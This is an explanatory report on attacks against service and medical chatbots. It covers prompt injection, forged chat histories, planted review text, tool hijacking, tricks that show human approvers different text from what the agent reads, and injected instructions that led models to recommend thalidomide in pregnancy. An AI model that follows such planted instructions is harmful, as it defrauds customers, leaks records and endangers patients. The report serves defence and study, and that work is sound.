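# Security of Chatbots in Customer Service, Healthcare and Virtual Assistants: Why Conventional Defences Miss New Attacks

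## How does a service chatbot work, and where can it be attacked?

A service chatbot is a program that answers customers, patients or account holders in ordinary language for the organisation that deploys it (the operator). Older service chatbots followed scripted menus, but current ones use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue text one fragment at a time. Many can also look up records, book appointments or issue refunds. This creates a security problem because the model that reads a stranger's messages also acts with some of the operator's authority.

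Both small and large organisations run these systems. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, which are ready-made add-ons that connect a website to a commercial language model. They found the plugins on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025, including shops, health sites and financial firms. The study left out larger enterprise platforms, so its findings apply to the cheaper end of the market.

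### One refund request

Suppose a customer tells a shop's chatbot that her new kettle leaks and she wants a refund. She controls every word of that user message, and anyone else who opens the chat window can also write whatever they like. An attacker can pose as staff, invent a returns policy or paste in a long document.

The shop's software places the system prompt, which is normally hidden from the user, before her message. The prompt is the operator's standing instruction to the model to be polite, refund only within thirty days, and pay only to the original card. An attacker usually cannot change this text but can often read it. Kaya and colleagues recovered system prompts from 219 of 300 live chatbots that used one popular plugin. Asking for the prompt directly worked in 1% of cases, and they obtained most of the others through a weakness in how the plugin handled the conversation history.

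A language model keeps no memory between replies, so the software sends it the earlier messages again each time. The operator should keep this record, but in eight of the 17 plugins, which together served about 8,000 websites, the visitor's browser sent it instead. These plugins did not check whether the visitor had edited the record, so an attacker could insert a message in which the chatbot had already approved a refund. Seven of the eight also accepted forged messages labelled as coming from the operator.

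The software then retrieves documents and records and adds them to what the model reads. For the kettle, these might be the order record, the returns policy and the product page. The operator writes the policy, but customers write the reviews on the product page, and 15 of the plugins offered scrapers that collected both without distinguishing between them. Kaya and colleagues chose 100 online shops at random and found that 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. When the researchers questioned the chatbots of those 36 shops, 13 gave details from the reviews, so customers' text was already reaching the model. An instruction planted in a review stays there and can affect any later customer whose question leads the software to retrieve that page.

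The model belongs to a vendor such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and an attacker at the chat window cannot change its inner workings but may be able to manipulate it by changing the text it reads. To issue the refund, the model makes a tool call, a request that other software carry out an action. The request names a function and supplies the order number, amount and card. An attacker tries to influence whether the model makes the call and what details it fills in. Kaya and colleagues tested this with a tool that posts notifications to a company's staff, trying to make the chatbot send a malicious link to the channel that everyone reads. Three Gemini models sent the link in all ten trials under each system prompt, although the attacker could only type ordinary user messages. Five OpenAI models almost never sent it.

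The tool's result returns to the model as more text, and outsiders may have written parts of that too, such as the delivery note on an order. Finally, the model writes its reply, which the customer sees as a message from the shop. Any text from the earlier steps may have shaped this reply, and an attacker who controlled some of that text may have put a false telephone number or another customer's address into it.

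### Instructions and data in one stream

Before the model replies, the software joins all this material into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then predicts the next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model has no separate categories for "data" and "instructions" inside it. It therefore processes the thirty-day rule and a sentence in a stranger's review in the same way, as tokens.

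In September 2022, Riley Goodside demonstrated the weakness by asking the language model GPT-3 to translate a sentence that contained an instruction to write something else. GPT-3 followed the instruction, and did so again after he added a warning that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after an older attack on databases.

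That older attack, SQL injection, exploits websites that build database commands, written in a language called SQL, by pasting in a visitor's input. A visitor who types the right punctuation can end the intended command early and start another, perhaps one that deletes a table. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program supplies the command with a blank in it and passes the visitor's input separately as the value for the blank. The database then treats whatever the visitor types as a value and never runs it as a command.

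Willison hoped for a similar arrangement in language models, with separate channels for instructions and data. Four days after the first post, he wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to beat prompt injection reliably. By April 2023 he had noted that separating the channels looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of the models.

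Part of the difficulty is that the same sentence can be information in one conversation and an order in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that an assistant fetches for its user. The email contains nothing to carry out in one context, but in another it amounts to a direction to share project details, which the system prompt forbids. The customer's complaint about the kettle is likewise both a report for the model to assess and a request for it to act on, so software that removed every request from incoming text would leave the chatbot with nothing to do.

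### Roles, and a ranking that the model has learned

Developers have responded by labelling the text and training models to respect the labels. Special markers show where each message begins and which role it has: system, user, assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or tool. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above tool outputs. Using generated examples, they trained the model to follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fitted the higher one, as when a user asks a car salesman's bot to speak Spanish. When the two conflicted, they mostly trained it to answer as though the lower-ranked instruction were absent, or to refuse if it could not go on.

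OpenAI has since added a developer role between system and user. The vendor now speaks at the top level and the operator just below it. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the intended rule exactly. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that the instructions at level i would allow, counting down from the top. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that overlap contains at least one reply, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it contains none.

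If the shop permits refunds only to the original card and the customer asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can satisfy both, so it should answer in Spanish and follow the shop's rule. If a review demands payment to a different card, no reply can satisfy both the rule and the demand, and the model should ignore the review's demand.

A conventional program could enforce such a rule with a check that runs every time, but a language model has only learned a tendency to follow it, and the strength of that tendency varies widely. McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), who work for the AI security vendor HiddenLayer, measured it in 32 model configurations in *IH-Benchmark*. Their 2,323 conflict scenarios included a simulated retail assistant that encountered a planted instruction in a product description and a health-support agent that encountered one in a support ticket. Overall, the models followed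 the higher-ranked requirement in 32.9% to 97.8% of cases, depending on the configuration. The average was 84.6% when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt and 69.6% when text from a tool conflicted with the user's task.

Some of the detailed results are more worrying for clinics than for shops. On average, the models refused to close other people's support tickets in 94.0% of the relevant tests, but when planted text contained instructions to misstate the information they had fetched, they resisted in only 45.4%. Adding a detailed warning about planted instructions to the system prompt raised average compliance on the tool tests from 63.4% to 76.2%, although it made almost no difference for the weakest model. One model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed every tool test. However, McCauley and colleagues built their scenarios from templates and did not adapt them to each model's defences,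 so a perfect score applies only to those scenarios.

More training does help. Guo and colleagues raised the robustness of one OpenAI model from 63.8% to 88.2% against human testers who adapted their attacks as they went. That is a large gain, but an attacker who can keep trying still has plenty of opportunity to succeed.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) suggest why the labels fail. They trained small classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity which role it assigns to a piece of text. Text in the style of one role still registered as that role when they wrapped it in another role's markers. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The vendor controls the markers, but attackers choose the style of their text, so if the finding holds across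 models, the ranking rests partly on evidence that attackers can fake.

Operators can also undermine the ranking. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that models learn fewer than five levels of privilege because training fixes the role labels. A shop's own stock record and an anonymous review may therefore both arrive with the "tool" label. Worse, seven of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues examined inserted retrieved text with the system label, which gave the writer of a review the same rank as the operator. Training then helps the attacker, because a model gives more influence to text with a privileged label, whether or not the label is correct (*When Context Gets Root*, 2026).

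### Terms for attacks and defences

In direct prompt injection, the user types text that makes the model depart from the operator's instructions. For example, a customer might get the chatbot to stop applying the thirty-day limit by claiming that a new policy has abolished it.

In indirect prompt injection, an outsider places instructions in material that the model reads, such as a product review containing an instruction to send buyers to another website. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Until then, people usually assumed that the user was the attacker. Their work showed that the user may instead be the victim, and may only have asked an ordinary question.

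A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, an attacker might request a phishing email written as a scene in a novel. Prompt injection differs in that it breaks the operator's rules rather than the developer's, but a single message can do both.

The defences often use two kinds of filter. A signature is a stored pattern taken from known attacks, such as a stock phrase that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions. Software compares new input with the signature, so a reworded attack may go undetected. A detector is a trained model that classifies input or output as malicious or harmless, such as one that labels each new review before the chatbot can read it.

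The attack success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated test conditions. It depends heavily on those conditions. Kaya and colleagues tested whether forged requests could make GPT-4o reveal a loosely written system prompt, with ten trials for each message label. The model revealed the prompt ten times with the system label, twice with the assistant label and never with the user label, giving success rates of 100%, 20% and 0%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a defence wrongly flags. For example, a filter that stops 20 of 1,000 honest refund requests has a false positive rate of 2%.

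### What attackers want

The most obvious goal is money. Attackers may seek an undeserved refund or defraud customers, who may trust a link because the shop's own chatbot supplied it. Others want control of an account, or personal data such as addresses, chat logs and medical details. Greshake and colleagues anticipated most of these goals in 2023, when they listed data theft, fraud, intrusion and manipulated content among the threats. Manipulated content includes harmful advice, which can hurt users even if the attacker has no access to any tool.

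Some people want free use of the model. The operator pays the vendor for each reply, so a stranger who gets a shop's chatbot to write code does so at the operator's expense. About 97% of the system prompts that Kaya and colleagues recovered included an instruction to decline requests outside the chatbot's purpose. An explicit ban on coding stopped every attempt sent as an ordinary user message, but some forged messages still got through. An attacker can also deliberately run up the bill until the operator can no longer afford the service, which the UK government's guidance *AI Insights*, updated in March 2026, lists as "denial of wallet".

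Some attacks through a chat window exploit ordinary software flaws without manipulating the model. Suppose the refund software accepts any order number without checking that the order belongs to the logged-in customer. A customer could then get a refund on a neighbour's order simply by asking. The model would have followed its instructions, and a web form connected to the same software would also have paid the refund. A few lines of code can fix this flaw. If the customer instead manipulates the model into refunding her own order after the thirty-day limit, better wording in the system prompt will only make a repeat less likely.

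A real attack can involve both kinds of fault. The forged conversation histories worked because of a missing check that web developers have long known how to write, and the maker of the most widely used plugin added a fix after the researchers reported the flaw. The flaw mattered because it let an attacker's words reach the model under a more trusted label. Anyone investigating an incident, including the Instagram account takeovers, has to work out which fault let the attacker in, because fixing one does not fix the other.

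## What has gone wrong in customer service?

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through a support chatbot. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the chatbot to email password-reset links to people locked out of their accounts. The system failed to check that the email address belonged to the account, so anyone who named an account and gave their own address could receive the link. In the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), Meta dated the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May.

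The figure of 20,225 is an upper limit, because some of the users Meta counted may have recovered their own accounts. Meta included users who had no two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone), whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Meta did not know what the attackers had read, but they had access to private messages, dates of birth and contact details.

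The security news site Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had posted pro-Iranian images on the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. SecurityWeek reported that the cosmetics retailer Sephora was also a victim. A video on the messaging service Telegram showed an attacker connecting from near the target's home town, opening a chat with the assistant and asking it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a code to that address, which let the attacker choose a new password. The people behind the video admitted that the method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication.

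### Meta's explanation and its critics

Meta blamed the incident on an ordinary programming error in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the Nebraska attorney general. It said the support tool had "functioned as intended" and that a bug in "a separate code path" had left the address unchecked. Meta switched the tool off on the day it discovered the attacks and cancelled the outstanding links. It promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

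Willison (2026), in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts*, doubted that the attack even counted as prompt injection, a term he had proposed four years earlier. He blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole account recovery process, which meant a single request could lead to a takeover. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

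The attacker needed little trickery in the published exchange, though, because the system granted a plain request. A web form missing the same check would have given away the same accounts, which supports Meta's explanation of this incident. Willison's objection still applies after the repair, because a chatbot that can start an account recovery leaves very little to stop a stranger from taking over somebody else's account. Meta has not published the model's instructions, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was ever supposed to refuse such requests.

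A filter for attack text would not have helped, because the attackers sent a username, an email address and a polite request, just as a genuine customer with a new address would. No signature would have matched, and a detector trained to flag such messages would also have flagged the locked-out customers for whom Meta built the tool. The attacker differed from the owner only in supplying an address that was not on file, which a few lines of conventional code could have checked against Meta's account records.

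### Acting on the wrong person's account

Other companies' support agents (chatbots that can act as well as answer) have also confused one customer with another. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes tests that De Ceukelaire presented at the DEF CON hacker conference. He is a founding member of Intigriti, which sells bug-bounty services (companies pay outsiders to report flaws). The tests earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends, so some companies evidently took the flaws seriously. However, the article does not give the number of agents he tested, so it cannot be used to estimate how common the flaws are.

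Several of the attacks began with email. Some companies let customers continue a chat by email, so the agent has to identify the sender. Some agents relied on the displayed sender address, which an attacker can forge. One chatbot accepted a forged message as the victim's and then sent the victim a phishing email from the company's real support address. When an agent could also read bills or change account details, De Ceukelaire sometimes received a copy of its reply.

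Email authentication is supposed to expose forged senders. In one attack, the authentication system checked an address that the attacker controlled, while the agent looked up the account under a different address in the same message. The attacker also found a way to make a victim's own mailbox send the agent a message containing text the attacker had written. Because that message really came from the victim's mailbox, it passed every check on the sender.

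Another group of flaws came from programs that interpreted the same email address differently. The rules for email addresses allow some text that mail software ignores. De Ceukelaire identified himself with an address of his own that contained such text. An agent passed it to the company's customer records, where other software treated the ignored part as a query about another customer, and the system returned that customer's profile. The company could have prevented this by converting the address to one standard form before any program used it.

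One-time codes helped less than they should have. An agent that limited guesses kept a separate count for each way of writing the same address, so an attacker could get more attempts by changing the address slightly. An attacker could also call the company's telephone line, where guesses might not be counted or the security questions might be easier. De Ceukelaire took over one account by phone after guessing the last four digits of a Social Security number. In most of these cases a better-trained model would have made no difference, because the software around it had already identified the attacker as the customer.

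### Forged conversation histories

The attacks on identity make the system misidentify the speaker. An attacker can also falsify what the chatbot and the operator have already said. Kaya and colleagues found eight plugins that allow this because they accept the conversation record from the visitor's browser without checking it.

Forging part of this record made attacks an estimated three to eight times more successful at producing unintended behaviour, such as writing computer code. When researchers tried to extract system prompts from live chatbots, a message forged to look like it came from the operator worked in 56% of cases and one forged to look like it came from the chatbot itself worked in 55%, compared with 1% for simply asking.

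Web developers have two standard remedies. They can keep the record on the server, where the visitor cannot edit it, or have the server sign each message by calculating a code from the text and a secret key. If an attacker changes the text, the code no longer matches, and the attacker cannot produce a valid one without the key.

Kaya and colleagues warned the developers of all eight plugins in October 2024. By December, the maker of the most popular one had moved the record to its server, which protected roughly half of the 8,000 exposed websites. The developer of the next most popular plugin, with about 2,400 websites, replied that some features depended on being able to modify messages. That plugin now logs a warning when it detects a forged message but still accepts the message. The other developers either did not reply or had not fixed this flaw when the researchers published.

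Signing messages fails if the server does not check the signatures properly, as happened with the rail operator Eurostar's chatbot. The chatbot sent the entire conversation to the server at every turn. CX Today's *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* reports that some messages carried a signature to show that they had passed a content check. TechRadar's *Eurostar chatbot security flaws almost left customers exposed to possible security threats* reports that Pen Test Partners, which sells security testing, found that the chatbot properly validated only the most recent messages. An attacker could therefore edit the earlier ones. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the testers got past the chatbot's restrictions, extracted internal system information and inserted HTML (web page code) into its replies.

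How much this mattered is debatable. Eurostar said, in City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, that the chatbot was not connected to customer accounts or internal platforms. The blogger mldangelo accepted the HTML flaw as a real bug but regarded most of the rest as advice on good design, and quoted the testers' remark that the issues "weren't desperately serious". That seems fair for a chatbot that only answered general questions. The testers were more concerned about what would happen if Eurostar later let the same chatbot handle bookings or personal information.

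Eurostar's handling of the report was arguably worse than the flaws. According to Hackread's *Eurostar Accused Researchers of Blackmail for Reporting AI Chatbot Flaws*, Pen Test Partners first wrote to Eurostar on 11 June 2025, received no answer, and reached the company's head of security through LinkedIn on 7 July. Eurostar had outsourced its process for receiving such reports and said it had no record of the warning. At one point it accused the testers of blackmail. It has since fixed the flaws.

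An attacker can also forge messages without access to the browser's record. De Ceukelaire sent a support agent an email that quoted a fake earlier reply from the company approving a $4,200 refund. The company's software displayed the quoted text as a genuine message from its own staff, and the agent treated the refund as already approved. A fixed rule in the refund software could have stopped the payment regardless of what the agent believed.

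### Strangers' text in the knowledge base

The programs that copy a website into a chatbot's knowledge base can pick up customer reviews along with official pages. Kaya and colleagues found that this had happened at 13 of the 100 online shops they sampled. All 100 shops used the same plugin, so the 13% figure does not represent online shops in general. It may also be too low for the sampled shops, because the researchers asked each chatbot no more than five questions and several chatbots declined to discuss named customers. The researchers planted nothing on the live sites, so they showed that the chatbots were exposed to text written by strangers but tested the attack itself only in the laboratory.

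Researchers copied 35 product pages from a seller of water bottles and built a simulated sales chatbot that could search the web. They added a comment to one page telling the chatbot to search for a rival brand. When an innocent customer asked about the product, the software retrieved the page. The attack succeeded if the chatbot ran the search and showed the customer links to the competitor. The researchers repeated this ten times in each configuration, with 11 models.

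The attack's success depended heavily on where the software put the retrieved text. When the text was added to the end of a loosely written system prompt, as some plugins do, the attack succeeded in 41% of trials on average. When the software gave the same text the low-ranking "tool" label, the rate fell to 13%. A stricter system prompt reduced it further, to 6%.

The models behind those averages differed widely. Claude Sonnet 4 followed the planted instruction in nine of ten trials when the text was part of the loosely written system prompt and in one of ten when the text had the tool label. Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and older model, never followed it in either case. Kaya and colleagues suggest that more capable models are better at following whatever appears in the system prompt, including text that should not be there. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the instruction in seven of ten trials even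 with the tool label, a strict system prompt and tags marking the retrieved text as data.

De Ceukelaire found that deployed AI agents could pick up planted text too. He invented a promotional code and posted it in a comment on a company's community forum. After the next automatic copy of the site, the agent offered the code to customers who asked about discounts and cited the comment as its source. On the operator's screen, the citation looked the same as one to an internal document. He also created a user profile whose web address resembled that of an official page, and the copying program collected whatever he wrote there on every visit.

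Kaya and colleagues built a tool to keep such text out. Websites usually put comments in their own part of the page, and the tool uses a language model to find those parts from signs such as usernames, dates and star ratings. It then marks them so that the operator can exclude them. On three pages from each of ten shops, it found the right parts with one false positive, for about five cents a page. The sample is small, and a chatbot without access to reviews can no longer tell customers what other buyers thought.

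### Stricter prompts and hijacked tools

An operator's easiest defence against these attacks is to rewrite the system prompt. To test how much that helps, Kaya and colleagues tried two direct attacks on their water-bottle chatbot. One asked it to write a short computer program, which has nothing to do with selling bottles. The other, described earlier, tried to send staff a malicious link through the notification tool, which should only report that a customer has mentioned certain topics.

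They tested three prompts. The loose one told the chatbot to be a helpful sales agent, the strict one added a ban on unrelated tasks, and the third also banned coding by name. They sent the attacker's text either as an ordinary user message or as a forged message from the chatbot or the operator. The table gives success rates for the five OpenAI models, the only ones that accepted additional operator messages. Each figure comes from 50 trials.

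| Attack and message label | Loose prompt | Strict prompt | Strict prompt with coding ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, as user | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Coding, as chatbot | 52% | 22% | 0% |
| Coding, as operator | 98% | 62% | 24% |
| Tool misuse, as user | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Tool misuse, as chatbot | 4% | 34% | 36% |
| Tool misuse, as operator | 30% | 40% | 60% |

Stricter prompts made the coding attack much less successful, but they did nothing to prevent misuse of the tool, and forged messages succeeded more often. Only a few models account for that increase. When a message was forged as the operator's, the attack on GPT-4o succeeded in none of ten trials under the loose prompt and in all ten under the strictest. On GPT-4.1, successes rose from one to ten, while GPT-4o mini never sent the link. These results suggest that a rule about the chatbot's job does not protect the details of a tool call,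 but they are not enough to conclude that strict prompts generally make tools less safe.

For those, the operator needs separate instructions about the tool. Kaya and colleagues had a language model rewrite the tool's description to state, for example, that the chatbot must use only the preset channel and topics. This lowered attack success by 40% to 75%. The change is easy to make, but it still relies on the model to follow written instructions.

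Small operators are adding tools quickly. The most popular plugin introduced support for tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers had found 144 of its chatbots with at least one tool switched on. Of these, 42 had tools built by the website's own developers. The researchers did not test those tools on live sites, but information leaked by the plugin suggested that some could look up orders, read databases or recover passwords.

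In August 2025 the security vendor Zenity showed what an attacker might gain from an agent with wider access. *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* (Mitchell, 2025) reports that Zenity's researchers copied a customer service agent that Microsoft had published as an example. The consultancy McKinsey had built the original with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The researchers connected their copy to a test version of Salesforce, a system for storing customer records. They manipulated the agent into revealing its internal tools and handing over complete records without a human approving any step.

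No real customer lost data, because the records were in a test system. Zenity's account, *Pwn the Enterprise*, also mentions more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents that its researchers found on the internet. Those agents were possible targets, but the reported demonstration was on the copy. Microsoft blocked the particular injection and paid an $8,000 bounty. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, told Mitchell that companies would have to manage such attacks because nobody could fix them for good. His company sells products for managing them, but the experiments with stricter prompts give his view some independent support.

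Zenity also attacked a company's staff through the company's customer contact form. Many companies automatically turn each message from these forms into a case in Salesforce. The researchers submitted a case with planted instructions, which did nothing until a sales employee asked Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases. Einstein then changed the email addresses of the company's contacts to ones the attacker had chosen, which would have sent future correspondence through the attacker's server. The attack worked only if a particular optional action was active in Einstein. Salesforce replied that its engineers were already working on a fix and closed the report without giving a date for the fix.

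### When a human has to approve

Many operators ask an employee to approve a refund or an account change before the agent carries it out. This works only if the employee sees the text the agent is acting on. De Ceukelaire found several ways to show the employee and the agent different things.

An email can contain a formatted version and a plain-text version of the same message, and the two need not match. In one test, the employee's email program displayed a formatted request for a password reset, while the agent read a plain-text version with a planted instruction. A simpler method hid the instruction in transparent text. In a third method, the attacker's server sent a harmless picture to a person's email program and one containing instructions to the agent.

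Even a careful employee could approve the wrong action in these cases, and more training would not help much with text that never appears on the screen. The operator would do better to show the employee exactly what the agent read and the details of the action it proposes, such as the amount of a refund and the card that will receive it. That would also catch some mistakes not caused by an attack.

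### Talking a chatbot into a concession

Many dishonest customers would invent a reason to ask for something they were not owed, but would never edit an email or a conversation record. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, measured how often five models complied with such requests. The test used 100 attack messages across ten kinds of service, including an airline, a bank and a hotel. Each model replied once to each message. Two models scored the replies from 0 to 5 for compliance, and Zhang counted a 4 or 5 as a successful attack.

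Attacks succeeded most often against the airline chatbot, in about 56% of cases, followed by the hotel chatbot at 28%. Success rates were about 13% to 17% for the bank, car dealer and electronics shop, and 2% to 6% for the healthcare portal, housing service and second-hand marketplace.

Zhang also compared five techniques: claiming a position of authority, disguising the request, splitting it into harmless-looking parts for the model to join, adding pressure or nonsense at the end, and telling the model to forget its rules. To separate the effect of the technique from everything else, Zhang fitted a logistic regression:

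logit Pr(success) = β₀ + α(technique) + γ(service) + δ(model) + η(judge)

Here logit p means ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds, and each term raises or lowers those odds. Zhang then used the fitted equation to predict each technique's success rate if every message had used it, with the same mix of services, models and judges. Splitting the request had the highest predicted rate, at 26.2%, followed by pressure or nonsense at 19.3%. The rate was 12.3% for both claims of authority and disguised requests, and 10.2% for telling the model to forget its rules.

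A similar calculation gave 26.5% for DeepSeek v3.2, 22.5% for GPT-5, 14.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-4o and 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.1. The margins of error for DeepSeek and GPT-5 overlap, so their order is uncertain. The gap between GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o is clearer, which suggests that upgrading a chatbot may not make it harder to persuade.

The ranking of services is less reliable than it looks, because the messages differed from one service to another. Those for the healthcare portal were often demands for a patient's private records, while some of those for the airline were requests for a refund or a waived fare difference. A model may refuse demands for private records more readily in any setting. The system prompts differed too. The online shop's prompt banned encoded instructions and changes of role, but the airline's did not. Several prompts allowed goodwill payments "within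 caps" without stating any caps, so the model had no limit to check a payment against.

The test also stopped after the first reply. A real customer can argue, come back the next day or build up a request gradually, and a real agent can ask for proof or transfer the case to a person. The simulated chatbots had no tools, so none of them paid out money. Under Zhang's scoring, a chatbot that agreed to send a private client list but said it had no access to it received a 4, which counted as a successful attack.

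The scoring also has weaknesses. The two judges, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were among the five models under test. They ranked the techniques in nearly the same order, but Zhang did not compare their scores with human ones and recommends that others do so. Claude sometimes refused to score messages with disguised content. Zhang writes in one place that the missing scores were filled in by hand and in another that they were left out of the analysis. The success rates are therefore best read as a rough guide to which requests to test further.

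A chatbot's promise can still cost the operator money, even if the chatbot cannot carry it out. Fast Company reports that Air Canada's chatbot invented a discount rule. A customer bought full-price tickets believing he would get part of the money back, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot had told him. That customer had asked an honest question, whereas in 2023 a visitor to a Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything and got it to promise a $76,000 vehicle for one dollar. A tribunal might well judge a promise obtained this way differently.

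Much of the public evidence for such attacks consists of screenshots, which are easy to fake. In 2026, viral posts claimed that people had got McDonald's support chatbot to fix computer code for free. An unnamed source told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that McDonald's believed the images were fake. The restaurant chain Chipotle had faced a nearly identical story in March. Its spokesperson Sally Evans said that somebody had altered the image and that its chatbot, Pepper, did not use generative AI and could not write code.

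Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* gives a different account of what happened at Chipotle. In this version, developers did get code from Pepper, and one of them, Maksim Soltan, worked out how to send requests directly to the system behind it. Another, Rob Dezendorf, connected that system to a programming tool, and Chipotle then changed its product to stop him. If Chipotle made the change for that reason, a doctored image cannot fully explain the incident. The two accounts still conflict, but similar misuse has happened elsewhere, including with Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus.

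Conversation logs could settle a dispute like this if they record what the model received. Kaya and colleagues found that, in the eight plugins with forgeable histories, the operator's dashboard did not show the forged messages. An operator who looked there after an attack would have seen the chatbot's strange reply but not the text that caused it.

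## What has gone wrong in healthcare?

An attacker who manipulates a shop's chatbot usually wants it to do something, such as pay a refund or reset a password. A medical chatbot can cause harm through its advice alone, which may lead someone to take the wrong drug or put off seeing a doctor. Some of this harm can't be undone, such as the effects of a dangerous drug taken in pregnancy, whereas a shop can often recover a mistaken refund.

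Patients also often can't recognise bad advice. Few know the normal starting dose of a painkiller or could tell a real clinical guideline from an invented one. Doctors may miss the error too. Some chatbots summarise the conversation for the doctor who sees the patient next, and a false statement in that summary is presented as part of the case. It can also stay on file after the conversation ends.

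Most of the public evidence comes from simulations and from tests by security researchers, so it shows more about what attackers could do than about how often they do it.

### A simulated consultation

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker could make commercial models recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios in which the attacker promoted a substance to patients. The mildest involved red ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure, where taking it could delay proper treatment. Others involved oxycodone, an addictive opioid painkiller, for a cough or a tension headache. The most dangerous included thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, for nausea in pregnancy. Five doctors on the team rated the potential harm as moderate in three scenarios, high in four and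 extremely high in five.

Each conversation had six stages: a complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety and follow-up advice. At the third stage, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's message before the model received it. In the moderate and high-harm scenarios, these instructions used details of the patient's case to make the substance look like a sensible choice. In the extremely high-harm scenarios, they cited invented research reviews or guidelines attributed to reputable sources. An attack succeeded if the main recommendation was unsafe or medically unsuitable.

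The main experiment used three small, cheap models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. Each model went through every scenario three times with the injection and three times without it, for a total of 216 conversations. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts, or 94.4%. GPT-4o-mini and the Gemini model gave the unsafe advice every time. Claude 3 Haiku gave it in 30 of 36 attempts and refused all three times to recommend thalidomide. The article gives two different counts of unsafe advice in the 108 control conversations, four and one. On either count, the injection clearly caused most of the failures.

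Lee and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded in 91.7% of the extremely high-harm trials (33 of 36), but they seem to have swapped this figure with the 93.3% (42 of 45) given for the high-harm group. The extremely high-harm group should have had 45 trials, from five scenarios, three models and three repetitions, and the high-harm group should have had 36. The six failed attacks support this reading, since three involved thalidomide and three involved oxycodone for coughs and fever. The correction makes little difference to the result.

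By the sixth stage, after the patient had asked about safety, the manipulated advice was still present in 75 of 108 conversations (69.4%). It persisted in 31 of 36 conversations with the Gemini model, 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 with Claude 3 Haiku. Asking the chatbot to check its own advice therefore gives patients limited protection. The manipulated advice persisted in 18 of the 36 opioid conversations, but this result is harder to interpret because the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at the same stage in 10 of 36 conversations that nobody had attacked.

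In October 2025, the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on three leading models, with five attacks on each. This time they put the hidden instructions in front of the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. In the remaining conversation, Claude began to use the planted material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the injection.

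The researchers had refined the attack and moved it to the start of the conversation before testing Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results do not show that it is weaker than the older Claude 3 Haiku, which had refused thalidomide. Five trials per model give only a rough success rate, but they are enough to show that paying for a leading model did not remove the problem.

### Who could alter a patient's messages?

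To carry out this attack, someone would need to control software between the patient and the model. Lee and colleagues suggest a compromised browser extension, a third-party plug-in or a tampered connection to the vendor. The attacker would not have to break into a clinic. As in other indirect injections, the patient would be the victim, but here the model would receive the attacker's instructions as part of the patient's own message.

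An attacker with that much control over a browser could also change the advice on the screen directly. But a manipulated model can adapt the false advice to the patient's case and generate answers that support it when the patient asks questions. A seller of supplements, for example, could use a browser extension to promote a product to thousands of people without writing any of the replies.

Lee and colleagues also warn that text planted in health records or other retrieved documents could have the same effect. An attacker would not need access to the patient's browser, and strangers' reviews have already reached shops' chatbots in a similar way. The researchers did not test this attack, so the 94.4% figure does not apply to it.

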